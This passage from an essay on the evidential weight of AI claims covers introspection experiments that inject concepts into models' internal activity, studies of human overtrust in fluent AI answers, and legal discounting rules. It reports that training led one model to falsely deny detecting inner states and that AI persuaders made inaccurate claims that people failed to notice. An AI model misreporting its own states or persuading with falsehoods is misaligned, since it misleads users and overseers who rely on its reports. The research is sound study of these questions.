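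Developers first train a model on a very large body of mostly uncurated text, then on a much smaller collection of example dialogues. They may then adjust it towards answers that raters prefer. The phrase "as an AI language model" did not appear in the 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the Pile, the text used for Pythia's first stage. It appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in a newer collection similar to the one used for OLMo 2, and about 2,660 times per billion in the example dialogues. OLMo 2's standard denial of consciousness therefore came mainly from text that people selected to teach it how an assistant talks.

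Šekrst argues that a model's report about itself is evidence for what it reports only if it meets two conditions. The first is that it must refer to the system that produced it. When she asked the finished OLMo 2 model to write diary entries as itself, 24 of 25 described a human day, with walks by a river or a jog through a park, so the "I" in them did not refer to the model.

The second condition is that the state must help cause the report. She compares a person who says it is raining with a recording of the same sentence. A listener can't learn today's weather from the recording, because it would sound the same in sunshine. Raters who choose between a model's answers can't observe its inner states, so if the model had feelings and falsely denied them, the rating process wouldn't correct the denial.

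To apply these conditions, Šekrst proposes a test with three requirements:

- the report must stay the same when someone reframes the question;
- "I" must refer to the system under every framing;
- either no stage of training made that wording the model's default, or researchers must show that changing an independently identified inner state changes the report.

None of the reports she studied passed the test. It excludes denials as well as assertions, so a developer can't cite a model's trained denial as proof that it has no feelings. The test doesn't affect other reasons for doubting that the model is conscious.

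Šekrst would exclude such reports instead of discounting them, because they look like testimony and lead readers towards a conclusion the reports can't support. Excluding a report is right if the model would be equally likely to make it whether or not it was true, since its likelihood ratio would then be 1 and it should get no weight. But tracing the wording to the training data does not prove that the ratio is 1. Children also learn from other people how to say that something hurts, and their reports still depend on pain. Šekrst accepts this, and concludes only that nobody has shown that these models' reports depend on the states they describe.

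Her models were also tiny by current standards. They had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while several of the models in the experiments below have hundreds of billions.

### What larger models can report

Some larger models can report certain changes inside themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested models made by his employer, Anthropic. He recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. They sometimes reported it before it had affected anything they had written, so in those cases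 they can't have inferred it from their own text.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that there were no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. Even at 3 percent, a positive report would have a likelihood ratio of about 7, making it good evidence of an injection. The absence of a report would have a ratio of about 0.8, making it very weak evidence against one. Lindsey himself says failures remain the norm and the models may have made up other details, such as one model's description of the injected concept as "overly intense".

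Another experiment, reported in *Latent Introspection* (2026), removed the injected pattern before asking the model about it, and had the model choose the concept by number from a shuffled list. Injecting a concept still had an average effect of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for random noise of the same strength. This is evidence against the idea that an injection merely makes the model more likely to output a related word.

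*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined when the ability to detect injections appears in training. One of the models was OLMo-3.1-32B, a much larger relative of Šekrst's OLMo 2. After the first stage of training, it often reported injections that had not happened. It learned to tell whether an injection had happened only when its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Training that selects answers by their wording can therefore make a model's reports depend on its inner states, even though nobody selecting the answers could see those states.

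The same work gives some support to Šekrst's distrust of denials. When the researchers removed the internal pattern that makes Gemma3-27B refuse requests, its detection rate for injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 percent. Many of its earlier denials were therefore wrong, apparently because training had taught it to deny having thoughts.

A model can also detect a change without identifying what changed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest openly available models, using 821 concepts. Under the best conditions, Qwen3-235B reported an injection 53.9 percent of the time but never named the right concept more than 13.9 percent of the time. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". Someone who repeated the question would often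 have heard "apple" again and might have taken the repetition as evidence that the answer was correct.

Lederman and Mahowald also asked questions with known answers. In one condition, Qwen answered yes 29 percent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its rate of reporting real injections in the same conditions, so false agreement can't explain the whole result. But a researcher who had asked only about injected thoughts would have overestimated the model's self-knowledge.

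In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models more precisely by changing their internal activity at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asking where the change was, if anywhere. Three models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters found the right position 44 to 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent by chance. The researchers had kept only the concepts that the models located most easily, which raised these averages. The results also depended on how the researchers labelled the positions. With shuffled digits as labels, one model reported a change in about 87 percent of the trials in which nothing had changed.

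Critics argue that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual, since they can't reliably tell a change in their internal activity from a change in the text they were given. *Latent Introspection* reasonably replies that changing the text also changes the internal activity, so a model might notice the change but be confused about its source. It is also unclear whether models know anything about themselves that other models don't. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgements about language in which a model's advantage in reporting on itself came largely from similarity between models.

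These experiments weaken the claim that a model's reports about itself can never depend on its inner states, and Šekrst accepts that Lindsey's result meets the causal part of her test in a narrow area. The experiments do not support a model's claim that it is conscious or afraid of being switched off. Researchers can inject the concept of bread and see whether the model reports bread, but they have no independent way to identify fear in a model and then turn it up or down.

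The lawyer can borrow the method, however, to find out whether the chatbot relied on the cashier's message without asking it. She can delete the message, give the chatbot only the stills, and see whether it still names the man in the green coat. If it doesn't, it was probably repeating the cashier's accusation. A cross-examiner can't test a human witness this way, because she can't remove one of his memories before asking him again.

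### Do people discount AI claims without being told to?

Research on hearsay mostly lacks direct tests of overvaluing, but Steyvers and colleagues ran one on AI claims. Their 301 participants read a language model's answers to questions with known answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers compared a right answer with a wrong one, participants had more confidence in the right one only 59 or 60 percent of the time. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time, so the models had useful information about their reliability that was missing from their explanations.

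Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. Similarly, students sometimes believed a child's false statements more after reading an interviewer's summary. In both cases, the presentation made a claim more convincing without making it more accurate.

Participants did trust an answer less if the explanation began with "I am not sure". Their estimates were closer to the truth when the researchers looked only at explanations whose stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence. Similarly, jurors in Sevier's CD experiment took account of the manager's missing glasses once somebody mentioned them. People seem able to allow for a weakness they know about, but a fluent answer may give them no sign of one.

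The researchers had picked many questions that the models found hard, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were right only about half the time. Participants who correctly judged how well those models did on ordinary questions would still have trusted them too much here. Newer models would get many more of the questions right, which should shrink the overestimate but wouldn't necessarily help anybody spot the remaining errors.

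Hackenburg and colleagues studied persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people discussed a British policy issue in writing with either an AI system or a human. AI changed their opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The advantage seemed to come from volume, as AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

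Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

This shows that people often fail to screen out falsehoods in conversation. It doesn't show that they fail to discount AI, because the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The effects also faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Jurors usually give a verdict much sooner than that, but unlike the participants, they don't normally converse with the evidence for a quarter of an hour.

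An AI answer may also lack a cue that helps people discount hearsay. When the manager testifies that "my cashier told me", his words remind the jury that somebody else saw the theft and isn't in court. A chatbot that answers "The man in the green coat" seems to be speaking for itself. It replies at once and takes follow-up questions, so nobody appears to be missing. But its answer may depend on the cashier's message and on training text written by thousands of strangers, and the user can't question any of them.

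Sevier's theory of psychological distance supports the same conclusion, because a chatbot on the user's own screen doesn't seem remote. Jurors also wouldn't become suspicious of the lawyer for not calling the chatbot to testify, because they know she can't.

In court the cue might partly return, because a security guard who testifies that "the program said it was him" reminds the jury that the identification didn't come from the guard. Jurors might then treat the program like an absent declarant, or like a thermometer, which people seldom think of as a source that could be wrong.

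The participants in these two studies were not judging trials. A direct comparison would give groups of mock jurors the same identification in one of four forms: from the cashier in person, from the manager quoting him, from the manager quoting a chatbot, or in the chatbot's written answer. It should also tell every group how often each source is right. If jurors who knew that the cashier and the chatbot were equally accurate still discounted only the manager's report of the cashier, they would be noticing that the cashier had not been questioned but missing the same problem with the chatbot.

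### A fixed discount

People could discount every AI claim that nobody can check by a standard amount, such as giving it half the weight of the same claim from a tested source. This rule would be easy to remember and would require no knowledge of how a particular model works. It would also counteract the pull of a confident, detailed answer when people are least likely to resist it.

The weakness of a uniform discount is that AI claims vary even more than hearsay does. A program that reads number plates and a chatbot that guesses at a thief's motives would get the same discount, although the program's claims might deserve nearly full weight and the chatbot's none. Mock jurors, by contrast, discount hearsay more when it has passed through more people, or when they learn that the declarant had a grudge.

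Still, someone who can't tell good claims from bad ones has to treat them alike. The average claim then deserves some discount, and the question is how large.

### Weight based on measured reliability

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90 percent of the time on those that somebody has checked. On questions nobody can check, suppose it is equally likely to be just as accurate or to do no better than a coin toss. Someone who can't tell which should expect it to be right 70 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5), so the likelihood ratio of its claims falls from 9 to about 2.3. If a person was as likely as not to have committed a theft, the model's accusation would raise that probability to 70 percent instead of the 90 percent its checked record would suggest.

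The result depends on how likely the model is to be guessing.

| Chance that the model is guessing | Expected accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 9 |
| 20% | 82% | 4.6 |
| 50% | 70% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 58% | 1.4 |
| 100% | 50% | 1 |

This is the same calculation that applied to unreliable declarants, and it supports the same kind of discount. A naive user who always gives the model's claims a ratio of 9 would do better to ignore the model once the correct ratio drops below 3, because he then overvalues its claims by more than a factor of two, in the sense used earlier. That happens when the chance that the model is guessing exceeds 37.5 percent. Applying the proper discount would be better than ignoring the model.

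A model's errors are correlated in a way that those of separate declarants are not. If half of all cashiers are guessing, a court that hears from 1,000 of them will get about 700 right answers. One model answering 1,000 uncheckable questions will get about 500 right if it is guessing and about 900 if it is not. The average is still 700, but a thousand users who each applied a sensible discount could all be relying on the same worthless source.

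For that reason, a party that wants to rely on a model should reduce the uncertainty instead of averaging over it. It could test the model on questions as similar as possible to the uncheckable ones, or wait until some of the answers become known. If this lowered the chance that the model is guessing from 50 to 20 percent, the ratio would rise from 2.3 to 4.6. The proposed Rule 707, now stalled, would have pushed lawyers to reduce this uncertainty by requiring proof of reliability in similar circumstances.

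The chance that the model is guessing is hard to estimate, because no score on checked questions can show whether that score carries over to other questions. The model could also do worse than a coin toss. If raters reward answers that sound right, training could make it systematically wrong where the raters share a misconception. If it were right only 30 percent of the time on those questions, and there were still an even chance that the question was one of them, its expected accuracy would fall to 60 percent and the ratio to 1.5.

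### Exclusion from high-stakes decisions

The case for excluding uncheckable AI claims is strongest in criminal trials. In the earlier example of 100 evenly balanced trials, jurors must be 90 percent sure to convict. If the manager's report were replaced with an accusation from the model, whose expected accuracy is 70 percent, jurors who gave the accusation its proper weight would acquit everybody. If they took the model's 90 percent score at face value, they would convict everybody, including 30 innocent people. That is far too many if a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

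In these trials, the accusation changes the verdict only if the jurors overvalue it, so excluding it does no harm. But in a trial with enough other evidence to put the probability of guilt at 85 percent, a correctly weighed accusation would raise it to about 93 percent, and excluding the accusation would prevent a justified conviction.

Courts have sometimes allowed AI output but limited its use. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing but warned that it could not be the only basis for a decision.

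A ban on relying only on the score leaves much of the danger in place, because a judge can mention a defendant's age and employment and still base the decision on the score. The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar problem with convictions that rested decisively on an absent witness's evidence, and eventually asked whether other safeguards made up for the defence's inability to question the witness. For an AI claim, the most useful safeguards would be access to the system and a good record on similar cases.

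Exclusion is harder to defend where doing nothing is also dangerous. A criminal court can acquit if the evidence is too weak, but a doctor with an unconscious patient has to choose a treatment. If she ignores an AI diagnosis that is right 70 percent of the time, she may have to rely on a guess that is right less often. Similarly, a defendant accused of stealing a watch may have only a program's match as evidence that somebody else took it. If the court excludes that match under a rule meant to protect innocent defendants, it might wrongly convict him.
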